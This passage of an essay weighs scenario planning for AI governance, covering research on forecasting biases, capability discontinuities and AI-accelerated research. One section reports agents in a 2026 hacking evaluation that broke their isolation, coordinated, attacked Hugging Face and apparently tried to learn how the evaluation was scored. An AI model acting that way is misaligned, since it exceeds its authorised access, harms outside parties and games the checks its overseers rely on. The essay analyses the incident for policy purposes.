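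The team is more flexible about this than Greenblatt's comment suggests. In the discussion below the response to Krier, one member wrote that the plan does not depend on total transparency and is compatible with looser rules. Governments could therefore begin with the chip register and the verification equipment, and publish research only once these work. Barnett and Scher's off switch also needs the register and the equipment, so supporters of a slowdown and supporters of a halt could back the same law for several years before they had to choose between the two policies.

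## Whether scenarios improve judgement

*AI 2040* supports its recommendation largely with a story, which a legislator has to weigh as evidence. A coherent scenario is evidence that an outcome is possible, because its writers found a route there from the present and noticed no contradiction. It is only weak evidence that the outcome is likely, because a skilled writer can find a coherent route to almost any outcome. Wack's team at Shell wrote the "three-miracles" scenario to show managers how improbable their own expectations were.

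Working through several scenarios could make officials better at choosing policies, even if none of the scenarios is likely. Researchers have tested this in a few experiments, mostly with students and people in business.

### Ten steps at 90 per cent

If a story about an AI treaty has ten independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The story will probably not come true, even though a reader who checks each step finds nothing unlikely.

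Readers tend to find a scenario more likely when it includes more detail, even though added detail can't raise its probability. For example, "an AI system blacks out Shanghai and China signs an AI treaty in 2029" can't be likelier than "China signs an AI treaty in 2029", because China signs the treaty in every future where both events happen. The longer claim may still feel likelier because the blackout gives China a reason to sign. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy and have found it among experts as well as laypeople, including in political forecasts.

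Defenders of scenarios can reply that the steps in a good story are rarely independent, because several may share a cause, such as public alarm after an accident. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of such alarm, and each step has a 99 per cent chance of happening with it and a 54 per cent chance without it. Each step then has a 90 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all ten is about 72 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent if they were independent. One step can also make another less likely, for example if both need the same few inspectors.

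| How the ten steps are related | Chance that all ten happen |
|---|---|
| They happen together or not at all | 90% |
| They share the cause described above | 72% |
| They are independent | 35% |
| Exactly one of them always fails | 0% |

This reply works only if the author estimated each step separately. If the author gave each step 90 per cent on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened, those figures already include the effect of any shared cause, and the probability of all the steps happening is 35 per cent whether or not they are independent.

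The same arithmetic applies to a base case. If it depends on ten trends and policies continuing, each with an independent 90 per cent chance, it also has a 35 per cent chance of coming true. A critic who dismisses a treaty because it depends on many assumptions should therefore list the assumptions behind "business as usual" before preferring it.

Authors may also reply that their exact story needn't come true because it only illustrates a wider class of futures. If there are 20 mutually exclusive routes to a treaty, each with a 1 per cent chance, a treaty has a 20 per cent chance even though each story is very unlikely. An author who relies on this has to say which details could change without affecting the outcome. For example, a cyberattack could replace the blackout. But if no treaty can work without trained inspectors, a register of chips and American ratification, the chance of a working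 treaty can't exceed the chance of getting all three, however many routes there are. The conjunction problem is therefore more serious for a backcast, which looks for the steps an outcome requires, than for a narrative full of interchangeable events.

### Imagining a future makes it seem likelier

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his victory as more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major post-season game, but the two groups did not differ in their predictions of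 the team's record. In both experiments, asking some students to also explain the imagined event made no difference. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely simply because it has become easier to imagine.

A chapter by the psychologist Reynolds and co-authors lists six studies, including Carroll's, in which imagining or explaining an outcome made it seem more likely. In one, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime believed more strongly afterwards that it could happen to them. Imagining the event also influenced what they later agreed to do.

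Carroll's students learned nothing about the election by imagining its result, so they had no good reason to change their estimates. Readers of *AI 2027* may have good reason to change theirs, because the story comes with arguments and data. But they can't easily tell how much of their new opinion comes from the arguments and how much from having pictured the events. One check is to read the assumptions as a plain list and see whether they are as convincing without the plot.

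In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described a related problem among specialists in politics. He asked them to estimate the chances of several possible futures for Canada and other countries, then to work through scenarios that broke these futures into more specific ones. Their estimates rose so much that the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100 per cent. Open-minded experts, who had generally been the better forecasters in his research, were more susceptible to this error than those committed to one big idea.

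An official might make the same mistake with an AI treaty. At first she gives it a 20 per cent chance, which leaves 80 per cent for no treaty. A colleague then asks her separately about a treaty prompted mainly by an accident, by an election or by a Chinese offer. Each sounds reasonable, so she gives each 12 per cent. Her estimates for a treaty now add up to 36 per cent, and unless she lowers the 80 per cent for no treaty, her total is 116 per cent. Adding up the figures would reveal the mistake. If readers of a scenario set are not asked for probabilities, they may make the same mistake privately, and nobody can correct it.

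The information people receive before they write scenarios can also affect what they write. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies with managers, executives and postgraduate students. Seeing real but one-sided views of the business environment first could dramatically alter how participants saw the future and which scenarios they developed. An AI workshop that opens with a briefing from a developer may therefore produce different scenarios from one that opens with a critic of the industry, even if both briefings are accurate.

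### Confidence, framing and flexibility

Many advocates claim that scenarios cure overconfidence. Schoemaker tested this on MBA students in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). The students forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share and gave a range around each forecast. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. Schoemaker suggested that a detailed story makes an unexpected future seem likelier than it should, which offsets people's excessive faith in the future they expect.

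Widening people's ranges is an improvement if they were too narrow. But two biases cancel out only if they work in opposite directions and are about equally strong. A vivid account of AI takeover may improve the judgement of an official who has never considered the possibility, but it will move one who already overestimates the danger further from the truth.

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) contrasts Schoemaker's result with an experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek (1996). Psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as the world's population and the murder rate in Chicago over five decades. Those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew more about their subject. Either difference could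 explain the contradiction.

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a legislator might support a safety rule that prevents nine accidents in ten but oppose the same rule when told that it lets one in ten happen. In their experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, though Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated this quality themselves.

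To get evidence from people who make such decisions for a living, Phadnis and colleagues ran three workshops for American transport agencies, which had to choose investments in ports, railways and roads for the next 30 years. The agencies invited company owners, executives, government planners and academics. In the first two workshops, each expert judged about 15 proposed investments and stated their confidence in each judgement. The researchers assigned the experts to scenarios at random, while balancing the kinds of organisation in each group. Each group discussed one scenario in the morning and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. After lunch, the groups compared results across all the scenarios. The experts answered the original questions again after the morning session and at the end of the day.

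By the end, participants had changed 55 per cent of their judgements in the first workshop and 69 per cent in the second, but their confidence was the same overall. On the second workshop's scale, average confidence went from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent. So this study supports neither Schoemaker nor Kuhn and Sniezek.

The morning session changed opinions in a more predictable direction. When experts in the second workshop changed their minds about an investment that was useful in their scenario, they became more favourable in 39 of 62 cases (63 per cent), compared with 47 per cent for all changed judgements. When the investment was wasteful in their scenario, they became less favourable in 48 of 70 cases. Experts who started out certain changed only about 36 per cent of their judgements, half the average rate. Some of that difference may be an artefact, because someone already certain can't become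 more certain.

Before and after the third workshop, 27 experts recommended ways to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option, building specific projects, fell from 65 to 50 per cent, while the share for one of the more flexible options rose from 12 to 23 per cent. An AI ministry might make a similar change by giving an inspectorate a budget and general powers instead of writing a fixed list of tests into law.

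These results are informative but less solid than they appear. None of the workshops had a control group, and people who answer the same detailed question twice within a week often change their answers anyway. The group decided by vote which investments counted as useful, so the experts may have been responding to each other's arguments rather than to the scenario. The third workshop's 351 pairs of answers came from only 27 people, who had all spent the day together, yet the statistical test treated the answers as independent. The questionnaire also stated which options were more flexible.

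Anyone comparing AI pathways should still take the morning result seriously. Officials who study a single scenario will probably come to prefer the policies that suit it, so a ministry that circulates only *AI 2027*, or only an optimistic alternative, is influencing the decision. A ministry exposes this effect if it divides officials between scenarios and has the groups explain their conclusions to each other, as the transport agencies did.

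### From freight planners to AI policy

Before these workshops, the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 studies that evaluated scenarios or their use. It found little compelling evidence for the large benefits that advocates often claim. The reviewers worked for RAND, where Kahn had developed the first scenarios, so they had no obvious reason to be hostile to the method.

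Only one of the 52 studies measured the effect of scenarios on organisations' performance. It found that British water suppliers and IT consultancies that used scenarios had higher profits. But successful companies may have more time and money for scenarios, as Phadnis and colleagues point out. Other studies found that participants thought they had become better at strategic conversation, or understood a problem such as climate change better. These may be real benefits, but they don't show that anyone made a better decision.

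The review also describes obstacles that matter more to governments than to companies. A public exercise may have to serve many departments with different aims, whereas a company's scenario team usually works for one board. Ministers with urgent problems may have little use for a long-term study. Research on businesses suggests that managers may reject a scenario if it contains a threat they can't act on. If officials react similarly, a scenario that ends in human extinction may persuade them less than one that includes steps they can take next year.

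AI officials differ from the students in these experiments in experience and responsibility, and the freight planners are a closer match. The planners advised public agencies about investments that would last for decades, and their answers informed real plans, although they were not accountable for the results. But they knew how ports and railways worked, and nobody has comparable experience of a superintelligence. Scenarios could therefore influence AI officials more, because officials have fewer facts to set against a story. But many people in AI policy already hold firm views, and the experts who started out certain were the least likely to change theirs. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

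These studies measured changes in confidence, consistency and preferences, and none shows that scenarios made people's forecasts or decisions more accurate. The main complaint in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues, 2023) is that researchers have tested few of the many techniques for creating scenarios. In *The Scenario Planning Paradox*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) argue that scholars have worsened the field's confusion by proposing new theories and classifications to resolve it. If this is true, they argue, the field needs much more empirical work to choose between the theories and methods it already has.

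Some researchers doubt that experiments can show whether scenarios improve judgement. Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar, objected in the 1970s that a laboratory removes the complexity that determines how organisations behave. Derbyshire and colleagues accept that the effect of a scenario exercise arises from many steps and from the people involved, but they argue that researchers can still test parts of it. For AI, a ministry could randomly assign officials to read either a scenario or a plain summary of the same evidence, ask both groups for forecasts about the following year, and score the forecasts at the end of that year. This would show whether the scenario made near-term forecasts better or worse, though it would not show who was right about 2040.

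Another way to test a set of scenarios is to check whether it would have included what later happened. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026) describes a program that generates every scenario its rules allow within a limited number of events. Starting from relations between six countries on 1 January 2021, the program produced scenarios in which five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. By the start of 2026, three of those five pairs had gone to war, and no other pair had. Five pairs picked at random would have included all three with a probability of about 2 per cent. But *Polyscene* appeared after the wars had started, so hindsight may have influenced the program's rules. The test also doesn't show whether reading the scenarios would have improved anyone's decisions. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence that scenario planning counters bias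 as mixed.

### Plausibility or probability

Many scenario planners ask whether a future is plausible but refuse to say how probable it is. Derbyshire (2017), in *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, defends this practice with ideas from the British economist G. L. S. Shackle. Shackle thought that people facing an uncertain future should ask how much each outcome would surprise them. Outcomes range from perfectly possible, which would cause no surprise, to impossible, which would cause the greatest possible surprise. A decision-maker then compares strategies by their potential gains and losses and by how surprising each outcome would be.

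Potential surprise follows different rules from probability. The probabilities of all the possible outcomes must add up to 100 per cent, so anyone who thinks of a new possibility has to lower the probabilities of the others. Degrees of surprise have no fixed total, so a treaty, a race and a domestic slowdown can all be completely unsurprising, and remain so when somebody thinks of a fourth possibility. In Shackle's system, a chain of events is as surprising as its most surprising link, given the links before it. A story made up of mildly surprising steps is therefore only mildly surprising, however many it has.

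Shackle's main argument against probability concerned what he called crucial decisions, which change the circumstances they were made in, so nobody can repeat them under the same conditions. Derbyshire gives the example of a state that develops a new weapon. Its enemies respond with weapons of their own, and the original situation never returns. Probabilities suit decisions that people can repeat many times, such as insuring houses. Signing the first treaty to halt frontier AI or building a superintelligence would be a crucial decision.

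Derbyshire also appeals to Shell's experience. Shackle wrote to Michael Jefferson, then Shell's chief economist, about the "essential unity" between his ideas and the company's scenarios. According to Derbyshire, Shell's first scenarios "proved successful beyond all anticipation". Wack, who directed them, made more modest claims about how many managers had acted on them. Even if nobody disputed Shell's success, one company's experience would be weak evidence for a theory of decision-making.

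The opposing view, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in the 1950s, is that anyone who chooses consistently under uncertainty acts as if they had assigned probabilities to the possibilities. In the earlier comparison of light regulation with a conditional slowdown, which used invented scores, the slowdown had the higher expected value only if the chance of hard alignment exceeded 30 per cent. A legislator who accepts those scores and votes for the slowdown is acting as if she thought the chance was above 30 per cent, but others can't ask her to justify that belief unless she states it.

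An analyst might use a rule such as minimax regret, which needs no probabilities. But such rules have drawbacks. Maximin, for example, ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is. Shackle's potential surprise has a similar weakness when applied to long chains of events. If one treaty needs a single government to act and another needs ten to act in turn, the second is more likely to fail, but Shackle's rule gives both the same score when every step is equally surprising.

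His position is stronger when nobody can list all the possibilities. Derbyshire and colleagues distinguish a "small world", in which people know everything that could happen but not what will, from a "large world", in which new possibilities keep emerging. They consider probabilities legitimate only when the list of possibilities is complete. An analyst can assign a 20 per cent probability to futures that nobody has thought of, but she can't work out how well a licensing law would perform in them.

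Both views can be useful, depending on how far ahead one is looking. Derbyshire and colleagues themselves say that real situations lie between the two extremes and that the near future is usually more predictable than the distant one. An official can reasonably give a probability that AI systems will pass a particular test next year, and can use several plausible scenarios without probabilities to think about the institutions of 2040. Plausibility is enough for deciding which futures to include in a set, but not for recommending one pathway over another, because the success and the collapse of the same treaty can both be plausible.

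### Who chooses the futures?

One political criticism of scenarios is that the people who write them decide which futures others think about. Ngo objects that readers can't separate the goals from the predictions in Plan A, but this objection concerns a single scenario. A wider problem arises if all the well-known AI scenarios leave out the same possibilities.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) examined one short text from each of three competing visions of AI. MIRI's *The Problem* warns that superintelligence will probably wipe out humanity and calls for a global off switch. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects technology and free markets to bring abundance if regulators don't interfere. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms, demands in its research philosophy that technology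 serve marginalised communities and defends people's right to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared the future each text describes, the social order it favours, the role it gives to science, and how much control it attributes to people.

Oldenburg and Papyshev concluded that all three texts are deterministic. In Andreessen's, AI leads to prosperity if people do not interfere, while in the other two it leads to extinction or deeper inequality unless people adopt the author's remedy. They think this determinism narrows the range of policies governments consider, and they see similar assumptions in official documents. The American executive order of 2023, for example, set thresholds by computing power, which treats a larger computation as more dangerous and gives less weight to how people use the result.

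One text cannot represent a whole movement. Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, compared several responses to AI before recommending a halt. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know how these ideas reach policymakers, so a law's resemblance to a manifesto doesn't prove that the manifesto influenced it.

The word "deterministic" is unfair, at least to MIRI. MIRI says that disaster will follow if nobody acts, which is a conditional claim, like a what-if base case. It also urges people to act, which would be pointless if the outcome were fixed. The criticism that such texts narrow the choice is fairer, because MIRI presents the off switch as the only adequate response. But Oldenburg and Papyshev's pragmatic alternative, monitoring observable effects and adapting the rules, also relies on a picture of the future. It assumes that harms will appear early enough for governments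 to correct them, which MIRI denies.

Even so, the comparison shows that none of the six scores in the Government Office for Science's 2026 set measures discrimination or surveillance, the harms that critics like DAIR care most about. If a country decided for good reasons not to use AI in policing, the scores would show only lower adoption, which an official could easily mistake for falling behind.

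Publishing a base case may also make it more likely to happen. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable. According to the study, such promises create a lock-in, because investors expect returns and governments have to deliver what they announced. An analyst who calls rapid AI development "the default" may therefore make it slightly harder to change course, even if she means it as a warning.

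### Would wider participation help?

If a few specialists choose the futures, one remedy is to involve more people, as Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) argue in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*. A wicked problem has no agreed definition, involves conflicting values and gives no chance to practise a solution. AI governance fits this description well. Wright and colleagues want the process to include everyone a decision might affect, particularly those whom organisers usually leave out, and to take account of future generations. They also want it to challenge participants' assumptions without threatening them, and to end with actions for which somebody is responsible. They don't test whether these features lead to better decisions.

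The best-known political example comes from South Africa. In the early 1990s, people with experience at Shell ran workshops in which leaders from opposing sides imagined how the country might emerge from apartheid. Spaniol and Rowland recount that the South African media kept referring to the scenarios, which had names such as "Ostrich" and "Flight of the Flamingos", for years. Practitioners credit the workshops with helping to negotiate a peaceful transition. Nobody can know how the negotiations would have gone without the workshops, but they show that political opponents can write scenarios together.

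Participation makes less difference if the organisers have already chosen which futures to discuss. In the British public engagement on AI, people could say which futures they feared, but only from a set chosen by officials and experts. People have more influence if they join early enough to choose the uncertainties and the criteria. DAIR would also pay them, since it regards taking part in research as work. Without payment, the people who have time to attend are likely to be those sent by their employers, which in AI are often developers and research institutes.

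Larger and more varied groups don't necessarily reach agreement. The European Environment Agency's review describes a Dutch planning project whose members interpreted the axes of their scenario grid in three contradictory ways. They never resolved the disagreement, and their publications used the axes differently. Members of the public are also as likely as anyone else to find a future more probable once they have imagined it. Participation can therefore make the choice of futures fairer without improving estimates of their probability.

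An analyst could ask supporters of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR to describe, for each group, one future they would welcome and one they would fear. She could then test every governance pathway against all six futures and let each group check the scoring of its own. A licensing law might prevent the disaster that MIRI's supporters fear but produce the stagnation that Andreessen's supporters fear. The groups could then debate how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be.

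## Where discontinuities strain the comparison

Governments need years to carry out a pathway, so a comparison of pathways has to stay usable for years. It can become useless much sooner if there is a discontinuity, which is a change much larger than the earlier trend in a stated measure would suggest. The measure has to be stated because the same event can be a large break in one measure and barely visible in another.

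### Counting the years that arrive at once

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, measures a discontinuity by how many years early it came. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has gained 200 units in five years. That gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity moderate if it exceeds ten years and large if it exceeds a hundred.

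AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) applied this method to 38 trends in technology. Twenty of them contained a jump of at least ten years, and 15 contained a jump of at least a hundred years. These shares are best read as upper limits, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Two of their cases concerned AI, and neither had a ten-year jump. One was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the boom in neural networks, and the other was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018.

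The size of a discontinuity depends heavily on judgements about the past trend and the metric. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if earlier ship sizes grew exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they followed a hyperbola, which steepens faster. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy per weight of explosive but not clearly an advance in energy per dollar, so a planner who tracked only the cost of explosives might have missed them.

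Ten years is also too coarse a threshold for frontier AI. A one-year jump would be negligible in the history of bridges, but in frontier AI it matters to a government that needs two years to open an inspectorate. Legislators should therefore compare the size of a jump with the time their institutions need to respond.

### A leap on one test and a steady index

ARC-AGI-3 is a test that consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in late March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July and 30.16 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls this model a "step-function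 change" but warns that the games are far simpler than the real world.

The Capabilities Index published by the research institute Epoch AI shows no such leap. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September. At that rate, the best score would have risen 3.3 points between the two releases. It rose 4.5, so Astra came about a month ahead of the trend. That difference may be noise, because Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

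Both results can be correct, because a test score doesn't rise in proportion to ability. Suppose that all the questions in a test are equally hard and that a model's chance of answering one correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the questions, both in index points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a curve of this kind to combine several mathematics tests. With this formula, a model 5 points below the questions' difficulty scores 0.7 per cent, and a model 5 points above it scores 99.3 per cent. At 14 points a year, AI covers those ten points in less than nine months, so steady progress would look like a leap on this test alone.

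ARC Prize noticed a similar pattern in its games. Once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so few results fall between failure and success. Epoch AI explains that the index smooths out such leaps because it draws on more than three dozen tests, with at least four scores for each model.

The scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize obtained the 62.7 per cent with its Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A second harness uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with this second harness, and 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to none. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including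 its own, compared the 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from the second harness.

AI Impacts' method works badly for tests with a short history and a maximum score. Even the leap on ARC-AGI-3 counts as small. The best score rose by about 7 points from late March to 9 July, a rate of roughly 25 points a year. Claude Opus 5 then added 22 points in 15 days, which put it about ten months ahead of that trend. The whole scale from 0 to 100 covers only four years of progress at 25 points a year, so no score could have counted as a ten-year discontinuity. An analyst who assumed exponential growth from March to 24 July would have predicted a score above 100 per cent for early September and concluded that Astra was behind the trend.

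Neither measure shows whether the capability that worries a legislator has suddenly improved. AI could go from useless to expert at helping novices build biological weapons within a few months while the index stayed on its trend. A base case therefore needs a separate trend for each capability that a policy names.

### A jump in capability

The first reasoning models brought both a jump and a faster trend. Other models had been improving by about 6 index points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored 6.6 points more than the best model of that June, which put it roughly ten months ahead of that trend. Since then the frontier has risen by 14 points a year. After two years, the faster trend had added about 16 points, compared with about 5 from the initial jump.

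An analyst can correct a base case after a single jump by restarting the trend from the new level. If the slope has also changed, every later projection will be wrong, and at first she can't tell whether it has. AI Impacts generally waits for two jumps in a row before accepting a faster trend. This is reasonable for a historian, but a government that waits for the second jump may lose a year.

A normative plan loses time in the same way. A backcast gives each step a date and assumes AI will have reached a certain level by then. If AI suddenly jumps ahead by ten months of expected progress, a law due in January 2028 has to cover the AI that its drafters expected in November 2028.

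A jump can also change who wants a deal. In *AI 2040*, China accepts a treaty because it is losing the race. By mid-November 2026, ARC Prize listed scores above 97 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, while the best listed Chinese score was DeepSeek's 5.81 per cent. Several Chinese models have no score, and the list omits the harness used for each result. If the gap is real, China has more reason to want an enforced tie, and the United States has less, than in March, when every model failed the test. A jump by a Chinese developer would have the opposite effect.

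Jumps can also make legal criteria obsolete. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of a 2024 Californian bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. The full cost, including earlier experiments, was higher, but a threshold that made sense in the summer had become doubtful by the winter. The governor had vetoed the bill, but if he had signed it, the legislature would have had to pass a new law to change the threshold.

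### When AI speeds up AI research

A jump can happen just once, whereas in a feedback loop each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. Whether the loop accelerates depends on how much faster each new generation of AI makes research and how much more research the following generation needs.

Suppose the first generation takes 12 months, each generation makes research 1.6 times as fast, and each needs 1.2 times as much research as the one before. The second generation then takes 12 × 1.2 / 1.6 = 9 months, the third just under 7 and the fourth about 5. The four generations take 33 months instead of the 48 they would take at a constant pace. If the two numbers are swapped, the second generation takes 16 months and the third about 21, so progress slows even though AI is helping. Evidence that AI speeds up research is therefore not enough to show that progress will keep accelerating.

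The evidence of a speedup became much stronger in 2026. Anthropic reported in September that its AI system Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. METR estimated that the pace of progress at the company had roughly doubled.

Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads, which is a reason for caution. The share is also a weaker guide to speed than it seems. Suppose it refers to working time and tasks are done one after another. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace in this way, AI would have to do half of the work, unless it also helped people with the rest. In August, Anthropic did not believe that AI had produced a sustained doubling of its pace.

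In April, Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had accelerated by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of four measures, including the Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. This pattern fits a one-off change in how companies build AI better than it fits a runaway feedback loop, which would be expected to produce a hyperbola. But several other accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well, so the result doesn't rule out such a loop.

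The fourth measure, a programming test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that developers have not concentrated on this kind of task, but there was only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. The other three mainly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and progress may not have sped up as much in other fields.

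A faster research pace in the summer of 2026 would also take months to appear in released models, so the index's steady rise to September doesn't contradict METR. As of November, there is evidence of a real speedup at one company, but not yet that the gains from each generation outweigh the growing difficulty of building the next.

A strong feedback loop would undermine a comparison more than a jump would. The base case could no longer use a constant doubling time, which assumes there is no such loop. The normative plan's dates would no longer match the systems they were set for. If the pace of AI progress doubled at the start of 2027, AI would make six years of progress in the three years to 2030, so inspectors who gained the right to examine models that year would face the systems expected in 2033. Plan A's treaty, which starts in 2029, could come too late altogether.

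The loop would also affect bargaining. A country six months ahead would have a lead equal to a year of progress at the old pace, and might expect to win outright if it refused to negotiate. The criterion of dispersed power would then need redefining. Light regulation earlier scored 50 out of 100 for keeping power dispersed, which makes sense if rivals can catch up with a leading company. If a lead of a few months could become permanent, the score would depend mostly on who was ahead when the loop began.

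### The test of July to September 2026

A political or institutional break is an abrupt change in rules, alliances or the conduct of powerful organisations. AI Impacts' method seldom works for such breaks because it needs at least two earlier data points to establish a trend, and a first treaty has none. An analyst can instead check which of a base case's assumptions about policy and conduct have failed, and can test this approach on the events of summer 2026.

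On 11 July, a group of OpenAI's agents taking part in an evaluation of hacking skills began a three-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

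In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic reported at the end of the month that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its most capable models.

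Axios reported that on 25 September the United States announced a channel to China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. Four days later, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors.

Suppose an analyst wrote a base case on 1 March 2026. She extended METR's trend, kept American rules and relations with China as they were, and assumed companies would follow their published policies.

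| Event | Would her base case have contained it? |
|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | In part. METR's tasks include cybersecurity, so its trend implied better hacking skills. It did not imply that hundreds of agents would cooperate against an outside company. |
| Training pauses at OpenAI | No. Forecasters had considered a large safety pause by a leading developer very unlikely. |
| Training pause at Anthropic | No. The company had dropped its pledge to pause less than a week earlier. |
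| US–China dialogue on AI | No. She held relations between the two governments fixed. |
| White House accord | In part. Outside auditing was already voluntary and remained so, but she had no reason to expect a joint promise from six companies. |

None of these events was a new law, so a base case that listed only statutes would have stayed accurate through the summer but missed most of what changed. The capability trend also held up well. Astra was close to Epoch's line, and by 17 November, less than eight weeks after the September pause, ARC Prize had a result for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. The assumptions that failed were mainly about what companies and governments would do.

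Anthropic paused some of its work after withdrawing its promise to do so, which is a problem for analysts who rely on written commitments. The pause was narrower than the one it had promised, but a current-policy base case for late 2026 still has to include the possibility that companies will pause voluntarily after an incident. A law requiring a conditional slowdown therefore adds less than it seemed to in March, though it still adds something, because companies paused voluntarily only after the agents had broken into another company's systems.

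The attack also fits the usual safety criteria badly. It was an accident in the sense that nobody at OpenAI intended it, but it was also a loss of control. An analyst who scored accidents and loss of control separately would have to count the attack twice or choose one category. Tests of one agent at a time could also have missed the danger, which came from many agents working together.

Political breaks can help a normative plan as well as harm it. In March, anyone writing a treaty scenario had to explain how Washington and Beijing would start talking about advanced AI. By October, they could begin with a channel the two governments had agreed to set up. But they shouldn't treat one month's diplomacy as a trend. On the day of the accord, Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

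### Branch points, triggers and reviews

One remedy is to build possible breaks into the scenario as branch points, such as the committee's decision in *AI 2027*. OpenAI faced comparable decisions in the summer of 2026, more than a year before the story's date of October 2027, even though the scenario's writers believed that AI was developing more slowly than they had predicted. A government that had planned only for the autumn of 2027 would have been unprepared. Adding branches helps only up to a point, because five independent yes-or-no events already produce 32 futures.

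Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, identify a related weakness in the common matrix of four scenarios. A team builds the matrix by crossing two groups of uncertain factors, and it might have written quite different scenarios if it had chosen two other groups. In practice, the team then treats any event outside the four scenarios as having zero probability, even if nobody intended this.

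Another remedy is to agree on warning signs and responses in advance, as the conditional slowdown does. This works only if

warning time > time to notice + time to decide + time to act

Suppose a warning sign appears eight months before serious harm. A regulator tests models every three months, needs one month to reach a decision and three more to make developers comply. In the worst case this takes seven months, which leaves one to spare. If AI progress doubles in speed and the warning shrinks to four months, the same response comes three months too late. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to link it to its own agents, so a rule that made developers stop when such an attack began would not have prevented it.

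Even an early sign may not lead to action. Wright and Goodwin discuss "predictable surprises", disasters for which leaders had all the information they needed. The cost of prevention is immediate, the benefit is vague, and nobody gets credit for averting a disaster. They ask whether airlines would have paid for armoured cockpit doors before the attacks of 11 September 2001. If a statute fixes the response in advance, no new decision is needed when the sign appears, but the legislature still has to accept the cost when it passes the law, and companies can lobby for a trigger that will never be met.

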